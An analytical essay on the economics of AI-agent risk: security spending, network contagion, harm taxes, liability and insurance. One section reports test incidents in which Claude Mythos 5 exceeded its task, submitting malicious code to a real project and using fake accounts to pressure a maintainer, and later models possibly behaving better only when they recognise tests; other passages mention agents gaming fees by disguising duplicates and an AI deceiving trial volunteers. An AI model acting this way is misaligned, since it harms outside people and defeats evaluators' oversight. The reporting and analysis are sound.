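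For any level of deployment, one more unit of security spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λα²θ/(α + d)². These are equal when

α + d = α√(λθ)

If λθ is above 1, the company therefore spends α(√(λθ) − 1) on security. (If λθ is 1 or less, it spends nothing.) The expected loss is then α√(λθ), so breaches and security together cost α(2√(λθ) − 1). Putting this into the profit formula gives

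profit = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

Profit is highest when the benefit of a little more deployment has fallen to zero, which happens at

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

When θ is 1 and μ is 2, a company facing no risk of a breach would choose a deployment of 3. With λ at 1.25, Choi's figure for financial services, it chooses 4 − 2√1.25, or 1.76. If outsiders lose as much from each breach as the company does, which Choi also assumes for finance, a planner who counts both losses uses a λ of 2.5 and chooses 4 − 2√2.5, or 0.84.

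Choi's formulas also show what happens if a regulator can limit deployment but has to leave security spending to the company.

| Who decides | Deployment | Security spending | Net benefit, including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1.76 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| Regulator limits deployment only | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Planner sets both | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Without regulation, the company makes a profit of 1.56 while outsiders lose 1.97, so in this example society would be better off with no deployment. The planner cuts deployment by about half and more than doubles the security budget. A regulator who can only limit deployment must cut it further, because the company still spends too little on securing each agent. Choi regards such limits as a fallback. Rules that make a breach less damaging, such as giving agents access only to the data they need, address the cause more directly.

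Better AI can widen the gap between how much AI the company deploys and how much the planner would deploy. If capability doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, the company increases deployment from 1.75 to 1.96, while the planner would reduce it from 0.71 to 0.50. More capable agents are more productive, but with greater authority they can also do more damage, and the company counts only half of that damage.

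The model's units are arbitrary, and Choi based λ on the average cost of data breaches in each industry, not on evidence about agents. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how many agents a bank should use. The link between capability and damage also disappears if companies keep permissions narrow. Many apparently do not. In a 2026 survey Choi cites, 74 percent of organisations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed. The model also leaves out attackers who respond to what companies do, which would probably make matters worse, and AI that helps with defence, which could make them better.

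### Why well-connected companies do too little

A breach can also spread from one company to another and then to a third. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a network of financial institutions that each decide how much to spend on prevention. Prevention here means limits built in beforehand, such as a cap on trades that an agent cannot exceed.

Suppose a software supplier serves ten banks, and a failure at the supplier causes one unit of harm to the supplier itself and an average of 0.12 units to each bank. The total harm is 1 + (10 × 0.12), or 2.2 units, but the supplier bears only one. In the model, the right amount of prevention is proportional to the total harm, so the supplier should do 2.2 times as much as it chooses to. The banks already do the right amount if they pass no harm on to others.

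If one of the banks could pass a failure back to the supplier, the supplier would take slightly more care, because some of the harm it caused would return to it. That would raise the harm it counts from 1 to only about 1.015. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this:

shortfall in prevention = k × (z − m)

Here m is the harm that a company's failure does to the company itself, including any harm that comes back to it through the network, and z is the harm that the failure does to everyone. The constant k depends on the size of the losses and the price of prevention. The shortfall is zero for a company that cannot spread harm to anyone and largest for the companies that can spread it most widely.

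In Nagaraj and Lee's example with 200 institutions, each can pass a failure directly to about six others. The average institution would need about three and a half times as much prevention to reach the best level, and requiring every institution to reach that level cuts expected harm by 39.1 percent. The parameters are illustrative, so the percentage is not a forecast for real banks.

Nagaraj and Lee expect less from voluntary agreements than Kunreuther and Heal do. In their model, a bank's reason to protect itself does not depend on what other banks do, so the banks have no better stable outcome to agree on. The conclusions differ because Nagaraj and Lee add up the harm from every route, while Kunreuther and Heal let a company lose only once. Adding up losses seems right for a series of small frauds, and counting a single loss for the theft of an entire customer database. Persuading companies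 to cooperate therefore has a better chance of preventing that kind of theft than of preventing repeated small frauds.

### When one company runs many of the agents

If the software supplier owned four of the ten banks, it would count 1.48 of the 2.2 units, including 40 percent of the harm it spreads. Similarly, if a developer runs a share s of all agents and harm spreads evenly, about a share s of the harm among agents falls on its own agents. A developer running 40 percent of all agents would therefore have a much stronger reason to be careful than a person in an epidemic, whose share is practically zero because she is one among millions.

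This works only to the extent that the developer bears the losses its agents cause. If it runs the agents for customers, the customers bear most of the losses, while the developer pays some refunds and loses some future business. It also has no such reason to protect people who don't use agents. Suppose half of all harm falls on agents' users and deployers, 40 percent of them are the developer's customers, and the developer bears a fifth of its customers' losses. The developer then takes into account 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the total harm.

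Concentration also creates a danger, because a model that many companies use is a more rewarding target. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, attackers who want money and fear being caught go after a shared model only when at least 36 agents depend on it, while attackers who mainly want to do damage go after it when 5 do. Splitting up the largest developer might make its models less tempting to attack, but it would leave each smaller developer with less reason to care about the others' agents.

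### Does reputation make developers careful?

Kunreuther and Heal expected passengers to avoid airlines that refused to join a security agreement. AI developers could also lose customers, and they take some precautions that mainly benefit other people. Anthropic, for example, adds safeguards against cyberattacks to its generally available models. Reputation is probably not the only reason, since developers may also worry about lawsuits or care about the harm itself.

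Reputation gives a developer reason to reduce risk only if people find out what happened. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, beginning in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed, so its reputation might not have suffered if it had kept quiet.

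But Anthropic said publicly, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it was analysing these incidents and another that British testers had reported. It later arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic also publicly described its models as reckless, meaning willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This is reasonable evidence that the company cares what others think of its safety record, but weaker evidence that the same is true of companies with less of a reputation for safety to protect.

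Customers also tend to punish harm to themselves more than harm to strangers. A programmer will soon abandon a coding agent that deletes her files. If it plants bad code in someone else's project, she may never hear about it, and even if she does, the agent may still be the best one for her own work. The Record reported that the 2026 incidents had raised questions about disclosure standards and liability, both of which could make harm to strangers more expensive for developers.

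### Can training make agents care about outsiders?

People care somewhat about strangers, but the German survey suggested that they give strangers' interests little weight. A developer could in principle train an agent to give outsiders' interests full weight, and the training would apply to every copy of the model. If this worked, it would close much of the gap between private and social cost without charging anyone.

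In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers. AISI found no real-world harm.

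The model may have treated the maintainer as part of the simulation, an honest mistake that a model that cared about real people could have made. When the incident became public, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know when the agent had realized its actions were real.

AISI (2026) therefore replayed the scenario in a simulation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. An agent that gives noticeable weight to outsiders should attack less often after learning that a target is real, because the expected harm is higher. Either Mythos 5 gave the maintainer too little weight to change its behaviour, or it did not accept that the target was real.

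*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 had the most pronounced problems, but tests of other developers' models gave similar results.

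A developer that only asked its model about harming strangers would have received reassuring answers. But the results show that a model can correctly describe harm to outsiders and then go ahead with it, so regulators and customers should look at what agents do when judging whether training has made them care about outsiders. The results do not show how often agents attack people in ordinary use, since the tests concerned hacking and ran without the usual safeguards.

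Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether attacks fell because training improved or because the models recognised the tests.

The two explanations can produce identical test results. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, but attacks 40 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 25 percent of tests, testers will measure an attack rate of 30 percent. If a newer version recognises 75 percent, the measured rate falls to 10 percent, but the model still attacks real people 40 percent of the time when it believes the situation is real. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, as it may have done with Mythos 5, because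 a model may see no reason to spare people it considers imaginary.

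## Would a tax on expected harm work for AI agents?

A Pigouvian tax would charge developers or deployers for the harm their agents are likely to do to other people. It would work even if neither the company nor the agent cared about those people, as long as the company wanted to pay less tax.

The main advantage of a tax is that each company can look for its own cheapest way to reduce harm. Suppose two companies run agents that each do an average of $100 of harm to outsiders. The first can prevent this for $20 by removing a permission its agent rarely uses. The second would have to spend $150 rebuilding its system. A rule requiring both to prevent the harm costs them $170. With a $100 tax, the first company removes the permission and the second pays the tax, so prevention and the remaining harm together cost $120. The regulator has to know how much harm the agents do, but not how much prevention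 would cost each company.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that governments could use the tax revenue to compensate people harmed by AI and to pay for the auditors and technical experts that other AI rules require. Companies already file tax returns and governments already audit them, so a tax could start sooner than a new licensing system. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax bills with a simple majority, whereas a filibuster can hold up most other bills.

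Their clearest examples involve things that are already metered, such as electricity. An Ohio electricity company told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Virginia's lawmakers have since approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Nobody meters the harm that agents do, and computing power is a poor proxy for it. The petrol a car burns is a rough guide to how much it wears the road, but an agent can leak a list of passwords with less computing than it needs to summarise a long report. A tax on computing would reduce the use of agents without making the dangerous ones safer. Faivre and Cen accept that measurement is difficult, and warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. They also think that some harms, such as loss of privacy, may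 be unsuitable for taxation.

### A fee for cluttering a shared database

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give a more specific proposal for shared databases that many agents search by meaning. If one agent fills such a database with repetitive summaries, the others get worse results and pay more for each search. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee on each new entry, based partly on how closely it resembles verified entries already there. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95 percent redundant, but little to add new, checkable information.

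Suppose 200 agents make a total of 10,000 searches a day, and a redundant entry adds a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each search. If the entry stays for 30 days, it costs the agents' owners $3 in total. The owner of the agent that added it bears about 1.5 cents of this. If storing the entry is worth 50 cents to that owner, the agent will add it when entries are free, but not when there is a $3 fee to add it.

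This harm is unusually easy to price because the database operator sees every entry before accepting it, knows which agent submitted it, and can measure how search costs change. A slightly wrong fee does little damage, and the operator can change it the next day. The operator also wants the database to be useful, so it has a reason to charge the fee even if no government requires it.

Even here, similarity is an imperfect measure of harm. Tomašev and colleagues note that redundancy is sometimes desirable. If two agents independently report the same fault in a machine, the second report is evidence that the first was right.

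They also suggest very small taxes on messages between agents to discourage spam and endless haggling, but warn that such taxes carry risks. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends a million messages to wear down a supplier would cost its deployer $1,000, while an ordinary negotiation of 200 messages would cost 20 cents. The tax would not stop a breach that takes a single malicious message.

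### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

The harm a new agent would cause may be unknown to everyone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that can release a product to everyone immediately or test it first on a limited number of users. They assume that the developer is at least as optimistic about the risks as society is, and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

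Let u be what the product is worth to a user, after subtracting any harm to that user. Without regulation, the developer is willing to release it widely if

u ≥ χ × D

but society gains only if

u ≥ (N + χ) × S

Here N is the number of people, D is the developer's estimate of the harm that one more user does to each person, and S is society's estimate of the same harm. χ (chi) is 1 if the developer suffers from the harm like everyone else and 0 if it does not. The developer therefore releases too much, both because it ignores the harm to other people and because it expects less harm than society does.

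An example shows why a tax may not fix both problems. An agent is worth $100 a year to each of a million potential users, and the developer charges them the full $100. The agent is either harmless or does $400 of harm to outsiders per user per year. The regulator puts the chance that the agent is harmful at 50 percent and so expects $200 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance at 10 percent and expects $40.

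Under a tax on realised harm, the developer pays for whatever harm occurs. It expects to pay $40 per user and keep $60, so it releases the agent to everyone, although the regulator expects society to lose $100 per user in the first year. The tax does make the developer withdraw the agent in the second year if it turns out to be harmful.

**A tax on expected harm.** The regulator could instead charge $200 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. A full release would then lose money, but the developer might still want to run a test. Suppose the chance that a test with t users shows whether the agent is safe is

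√(t ÷ 1,000,000)

Each test user costs the developer $100 after tax, which matches the regulator's estimate of the cost to society. But the developer and the regulator disagree about what the test is worth. If the agent proves safe, selling it to everyone in the second year is worth $100 million. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance of this, so it values a conclusive test at $50 million, while the developer values it at $90 million.

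The regulator would choose 62,500 test users, the number at which one more user adds as much expected information as expected harm. The developer chooses 202,500 because, although the tax corrects the price of testing, the developer is still too optimistic about the result.

A tax of $280 in the first year would lead this developer to reduce its test to 62,500 people. But a developer that shared the regulator's 50 percent estimate would then test on only about 19,300 people, fewer than is best for society. The regulator cannot solve this by asking developers what they believe, because they would all claim to be pessimistic to get the lower tax.

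Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator cap the test at 62,500 users. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to test on that many or more, so they all choose the maximum, and the regulator never has to find out what each one believes. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

| Policy | Users in the first year | Expected net benefit to society over two years |
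|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000,000 | −$200 million |
| Tax on realised harm | 1,000,000 | −$50 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 202,500 | $2.25 million |
| Limited release, then a decision | 62,500 | $6.25 million |

The last column uses the regulator's estimate of the risk, just as Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by society's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of 10 percent is correct instead, an immediate full release is worth $150 million over the two years and the limited release only about $26 million. A tax on realised harm would then be the better policy, because it leaves the decision to the party with the better estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that such taxes work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides do not disagree much.

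Other industries already use limited releases. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator introduced "sandboxes", in which companies test products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. Some AI developers also limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this release as the kind of test their model predicts.

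A small test may miss harm that spreads between agents. In the model, total harm is proportional to the number of users, so a regulator can estimate the harm to a large group from a small one. But suppose every agent reads every other agent's messages, and each reader has a 1 percent chance of copying unsafe behaviour and passing it on. In a test with 51 agents, the first unsafe agent would spread the behaviour to an average of 0.5 others (an R of 0.5), and any outbreak would soon die out. In a release to 1,001 agents, R would be 10, and an outbreak could spread widely. The regulator would learn very little about this risk from the small test, so tests of agents that communicate should also include large simulated populations.

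### A model in which the tax does work

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about taxes. In his model, scientists choose which of two competing technologies to improve, and companies choose which to use. Either technology may turn out to be harmful. If the provider pays a tax equal to expected harm, set before the final round of research and adoption, both the scientists and the companies make the best choices for society. (The proof relies on a particular formula for how research effort turns into results.)

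The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about beliefs. In Gans's model, everybody starts with the same estimate of the risk and revises it in the same way given new evidence. If the developer in the earlier example also thought there was a 50 percent chance of harm, it would value a conclusive test at $50 million, and the $200 tax would lead it to choose exactly 62,500 test users.

The disagreement is also narrower than it seems. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a tax can still lead to the right final decision after the test, because the regulator can charge nothing if the product is good for society and take all the revenue if it is not. The tax fails earlier, at the choice of how many people should take part in the test. Gans's main case doesn't have this problem, because both technologies are worth trying from the start despite the risk.

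Gans is less favourable to taxes when a regulator can tax only harm already demonstrated, which he thinks may be all that is politically possible. Suppose technology A is worth $120 to a company and is known to do $60 of harm. Technology B is worth $65 and has a 50 percent chance of doing $100 of harm. After subtracting expected harm, A is worth $60 to society and B only $15. But if the regulator taxes only A, the company keeps $60 from A and $65 from B, so it chooses B.

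If the company has to pay for any harm that occurs, it expects to pay $50 in damages for using B, so it chooses A instead. Gans finds that making companies liable does at least as well as taxing only known harm, and that the tax does at least as well as banning the use of harmful technologies. But a company convinced that B is harmless expects to pay no damages, so it still chooses B.

A tax can be better than a ban because it allows people to use a technology if it later improves enough to justify its harm. If a technology is worth $100 and does $150 of harm, a $150 tax stops people from using it. If researchers later double its value to $200, people can use it, pay the tax and still be better off. A permanent ban would prevent that use and give researchers no reason to improve the technology. If the harm were $250, even the improved version would not be worth using, and Gans accepts that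 the case for a ban is then stronger.

### Charges, limits and thresholds

Even if everybody agrees about the risk, a regulator may not know how companies will respond to a charge. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic comparison between charging for an activity and limiting it. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise the result, a limit works better when companies' marginal costs are fairly flat, because a small error in the charge then changes their behaviour a lot. The standard theory also compares the slope of those costs with how quickly harm rises as activity increases. If harm rises steeply, too much activity does a lot of damage, so a limit is safer.

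Both conditions could hold for communicating agents. Copying an agent or sending its message to more readers costs very little, and contagion gets much worse as R approaches 1. Take a network of millions of agents on which each reader has a 0.1 percent chance of copying unsafe behaviour and passing it on. While R is below 1, one misbehaving agent leads to an average of R ÷ (1 − R) further cases.

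| Readers per message | R | Further cases from one misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 750 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | Outbreak possible |

Suppose a regulator wants to keep each message to 900 readers. It believes that the 900th reader is worth $1 a month to a deployer and that each additional reader is worth a hundredth of a cent less than the one before, so it charges $1 a month per reader. If every reader is actually worth 2 cents more, a 2 percent error in the regulator's estimate, deployers expand to 1,100 readers and R rises from 0.9 to 1.1, which makes an outbreak possible.

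With a limit of 900 readers, the same error would do little damage, because each deployer would lose 200 readers worth a total of only $2 more than the charge on them.

The database is the opposite case because each redundant entry adds about the same amount to everyone's search costs. A $3 fee is therefore right even if the operator doesn't know what the entries are worth to the agents' owners. A limit on the number of entries could keep out valuable information on a busy day and let in clutter on a quiet one.

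A charge can also work like a limit. The regulator could charge $1 each for the first 900 readers and $100 for every reader after that. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise show that a tax can have the same effect as their limited-release policy if it takes all the developer's revenue whenever the developer picks the wrong number of test users. They object to a tax at the same rate per user, whereas a tax that jumps this sharply is close to a rule with a fine attached.

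### Harm that nobody can undo

Withdrawing a product after a bad test result works only if the developer can still withdraw it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may cause a disaster, when some industries could not stop using it afterwards. People become more confident that the technology is safe the longer it goes without a disaster, so the best policy is to start with the industries where it could do the least damage and add others gradually.

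In the model, faster progress can justify adopting the technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. In their main example, the damage is at least as large as the technology's entire output. Full adoption in that example should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster progress instead justifies wider adoption.

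Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this for a particular industry is

tax = μλη × (δ − γ) ÷ (ρ − g) × Q

The first three terms measure the risk: the probability that the technology is disaster-prone (μ), the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive (λ), and the chance that the industry could not stop using the technology afterwards (η). The damage to society is δ and the part companies bear is γ, both as multiples of output. The discount rate is ρ, the technology's growth rate is g, and Q is the industry's output with the technology.

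Acemoglu and Lensman use a 20 percent chance that the technology is disaster-prone, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster and a 50 percent chance of being unable to stop. Consider an industry where the damage to society would be four times output and companies would bear half of it. With a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2.6 percent, the tax is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × (4 − 2) ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) = 0.71

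or 71 percent of output. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disaster-prone falls to about 13 percent, and the tax falls to 47 percent of output. With growth of 3.8 percent, the initial tax would be five times output, which amounts to a ban. These figures are illustrations, but they show that the right tax can depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows precisely.

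The tax also has to differ between industries. Suppose a disaster at hospitals would do damage worth three times their output, and the hospitals would bear all of that damage. A disaster at social media platforms would do damage worth five times their output, but the platforms would bear only a fifth of it. Hospitals should adopt the technology first, but without regulation the platforms adopt it first because they have less to lose. Taxing both at the same rate delays both, and the platforms still adopt first.

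When regulators cannot set a different tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries adopt the technology freely and keeping the most dangerous industries out until it has a longer safety record. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it restricts whole industries rather than the number of test users. Combining it with a uniform tax works better than using either alone.

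Their argument for waiting depends on people learning about the risk while few industries use the technology. In the main model, the amount learned does not depend on how many adopt it. Gans assumes instead that people discover harm by using a technology, so they would learn nothing by waiting. Agents probably fall somewhere in between. Laboratory tests have revealed many ways agents misbehave, but in the attack on Hugging Face, a large number of agents met in a way nobody had planned.

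Some agents are also harder to withdraw than others. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so a regulator that waits for harm may be able to do little about it. For an irreversible release, Guerreiro and colleagues' policy becomes a single decision to allow or forbid it. A stricter test before release therefore makes more sense for downloadable models than for otherwise similar ones that the developer controls.

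### Programs that learn what to charge

A regulator might not need to calculate the tax if a program could find it by trial and error. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a "tax planner" to do this in simple games. The planner learned to maximise the total reward across all agents, while each of the other agents learned to maximise its own.

The planner takes a share of each agent's reward and redistributes the money:

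new reward = own reward − (tax rate × own reward) + (share of the pool × all tax collected)

In Cleanup, one of the games, agents collect apples beside a river. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river, but cleaning earns nothing. Suppose one agent collects ten apples while another cleans, giving up three apples it could have collected. If the planner taxes the first agent at 40 percent and gives the proceeds to the cleaner, the cleaner earns four apples and is better off cleaning.

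Hua and colleagues report that their method produced higher total rewards than the leading alternatives in Cleanup and another game, Escape Room. Unlike any tax authority, the planner saw the entire state of the game, every agent's action, and exactly how much reward each agent received. The proof that the planner learns the correct tax also leaves out the agents' influence on each other, which is a serious omission for contagion.

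The agents in these games also learned from rewards that included the tax, whereas a deployed language model does not usually learn from its deployer's tax bills. Fines did reduce collusion among language-model agents in the simulated market described earlier, but those agents were told to maximise profit and were told about each fine.

### Does an agent respond to a charge its deployer pays?

An agent has no reason to respond to a charge it knows nothing about. If a hotel group pays $1,000 whenever its booking agent sends spam, the agent will behave as before until someone intervenes. The hotel group could tell the agent to count the charge as a cost, remove its ability to send bulk messages, or switch to a safer model. The last two can work even if the agent doesn't take money into account.

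The tax has to fall when a deployer makes an agent safer. Suppose an ordinary agent does an average of $100 of harm a year, and running it in an isolated environment would reduce this to $10 at a cost of $30. If the government charges $100 for every agent, the deployer may use fewer agents, but it has no reason to make them safer. If the government charges $100 for an ordinary agent and $10 for an isolated one, the deployer saves $60 by isolating the agent.

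A charge based on one or two precautions still leaves out the others. *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* says governments use corrective taxes mainly for pollution partly because a tax usually cannot include everything that significantly affects expected harm. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* makes the related point that a uniform tax is easy to design only if one more unit of activity does the same harm whoever is responsible. Two companies running the same model can do very different amounts of harm if one gives it access to a calendar and the other to a payroll system.

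Liability avoids some of this difficulty, since a court has to measure only the harm that occurred. But *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* notes that liability gives people less reason to be careful if they might not be sued. A tax collected in advance still works when victims never learn whose agent harmed them, which may be common when agents pass messages through several companies.

Who pays the charge also affects which precautions people take. A developer can train its model to resist malicious instructions, which makes every copy safer, but it cannot easily stop a deployer from granting unnecessary permissions. If the government charges only the developer, the developer will pass on some of the cost through higher prices, and a careful deployer will pay the same increase as a careless one. If the government instead charges deployers according to the model they use and the permissions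 they grant, deployers have a reason to grant fewer permissions and to pay more for a safer model.

An agent told about a charge may also find a way to reduce the charge without reducing the harm. For example, an agent told to keep database fees low could reword old summaries until they passed the similarity test as new. The fee would fall, but the clutter would remain, and other agents would find the duplicates harder to recognise. The database operator would need to check a sample of entries by other means and charge the deployer for any disguised copies it found.

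## Can liability, insurance, platform rules or current law do the job?

A court that orders damages after an accident doesn't have to predict the harm, which is the hardest part of setting a tax. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this kind of liability with safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. He argued that which works better depends on whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the responsible company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

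A company that knows its own risks can choose precautions better than a regulator can, as long as it expects to pay for its mistakes. If it would go bankrupt first, or if its victims would never identify it, the threat of damages deters it less and the case for regulation is stronger. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check everyone.

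Suppose a small travel firm's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of a breach that does $10 million of harm to strangers, an average of $100,000 a year. Running the agent in an isolated environment would prevent this for $40,000 a year. But the firm has only $5 million, and there is an even chance that the victims never trace the breach to it. It expects to pay 1% × 50% × $5 million, or $25,000 a year, so it does not isolate the agent.

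A rule requiring isolation would fix this, but it would also make a firm whose agent could do at most $1 million of harm spend $40,000 to prevent an average loss of $10,000. A regulator often can't tell the two firms apart. Shavell (1983) finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation alone gets the level of risk right, and that using both is generally best. If a bank's isolated agent could still do $100 million of harm with the same probabilities, the bank would expect to pay $500,000 a year in damages, so liability would give it a reason to do more than the rule requires.

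### Who knows how risky an agent is?

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and deployers know which permissions they have granted. This favours liability on Shavell's first test. But liability also affects how much developers try to learn about their models.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that a developer's own safety tests can become evidence against it. A test that reveals a danger helps victims prove what caused their injuries. It also shows that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead a court to award punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer therefore has a reason not to test, as did the dinner host who faced a charge after a positive test.

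Makers of chemicals and cars face this temptation too, but regulators can order them to test their products and disclose the results. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no comparable rules, although society depends on them to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures could raise the damages for developers that failed to investigate or to hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough and concludes that the law must require investigation before harm occurs.

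His argument rests mainly on incentives and on the history of lawsuits over toxic substances. Developers have other motives, as Anthropic's disclosure of its 2026 incidents suggests. But the developers most tempted to avoid testing are the least likely to reveal that they avoided it.

### Tracing harm through a chain of agents

Victims of an infection can rarely prove who infected them. AI agents can leave much better evidence, if somebody keeps records. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what each customer does with it. But if an attacker uses a downloaded model, Ramakrishnan notes, the victims will often be unable to show which model it was. Liability can therefore reward a developer for releasing a model for download, because its use is harder to trace, even if releasing it that way is more dangerous.

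In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note that when an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write malicious code, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part.

Even after identifying the agent, a victim must prove that the defendant took too little care and that this caused the injury. That is the test under negligence law, the usual basis for such lawsuits in the United States. For example, a hotel guest's card details might leak after a booking agent obeys a malicious message. Even if she discovers that the developer skipped some security tests, she still has to show that the tests would have found the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back.

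Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, considers this too heavy a burden. He wants courts to apply strict liability, which makes the injurer pay no matter how careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to blasting rock with dynamite. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the burden of proof in similar cases. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts often presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. For AI, Ramakrishnan would go further. He proposes that a jury should be able to find a developer negligent solely because its model did something that would be a serious crime or wrong if a person did it.

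This would help the hotel guest but do less for people harmed by agents that each behave sensibly. When one trading agent sells because another's sales have pushed down the price, no single model has malfunctioned. Long chains also let each company blame someone else. The hotel can blame the model, the laboratory can blame the permissions the hotel granted, and both can blame the stranger who sent the message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Australian government report from August 2026, lists standards for identifying agents as part of the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

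### Losses larger than a developer's assets

Even a victim with perfect evidence can't collect money that the defendant doesn't have. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion, choosing between three safety programmes for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability the developer can lose at most its $5 billion, so the catastrophe would cost it far less than it would cost society.

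| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer buys the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law would do better here, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing and so gains from each improvement.

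On his own figures, this works only up to a point. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can pay $50 million and owe no damages, which is cheaper than the $60 million expected cost of the basic programme. If courts require the comprehensive programme, meeting the standard costs $200 million, so the developer does better to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. A court would therefore have to require less care than is best to get any improvement, whereas a regulator that can block the release could insist on the comprehensive programme.

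The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has already caused a disaster and expects to lose everything in court. It may rush out a riskier product, hoping to earn enough to survive, since a second disaster would cost it little more.

Making every company in the chain responsible for the full amount would help somewhat. Weil, in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals, estimates that this would raise the largest payable claim less than tenfold. Companies can usually pay for an ordinary breach, such as the hotel group's $1 million breach. The problem is greatest for small deployers with powerful agents and for the worst disasters any developer could cause.

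### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would charge developers before losses become too large to pay. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for that harm and for the larger risk it took.

His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. They can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people, which might have done far more damage elsewhere.

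The size of each award depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and a developer can pay at most $20 billion at a time. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, adding $10 billion to the award for each near miss would cover the whole risk. With only 10, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay.

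Weil accepts the main objection to the proposal, which is that punitive damages do little if the worst disasters are likely to come without warning, or if developers expect them to. He also acknowledges that an AI system aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do great harm. In that case, he would consider requiring approval before release, as with medicines.

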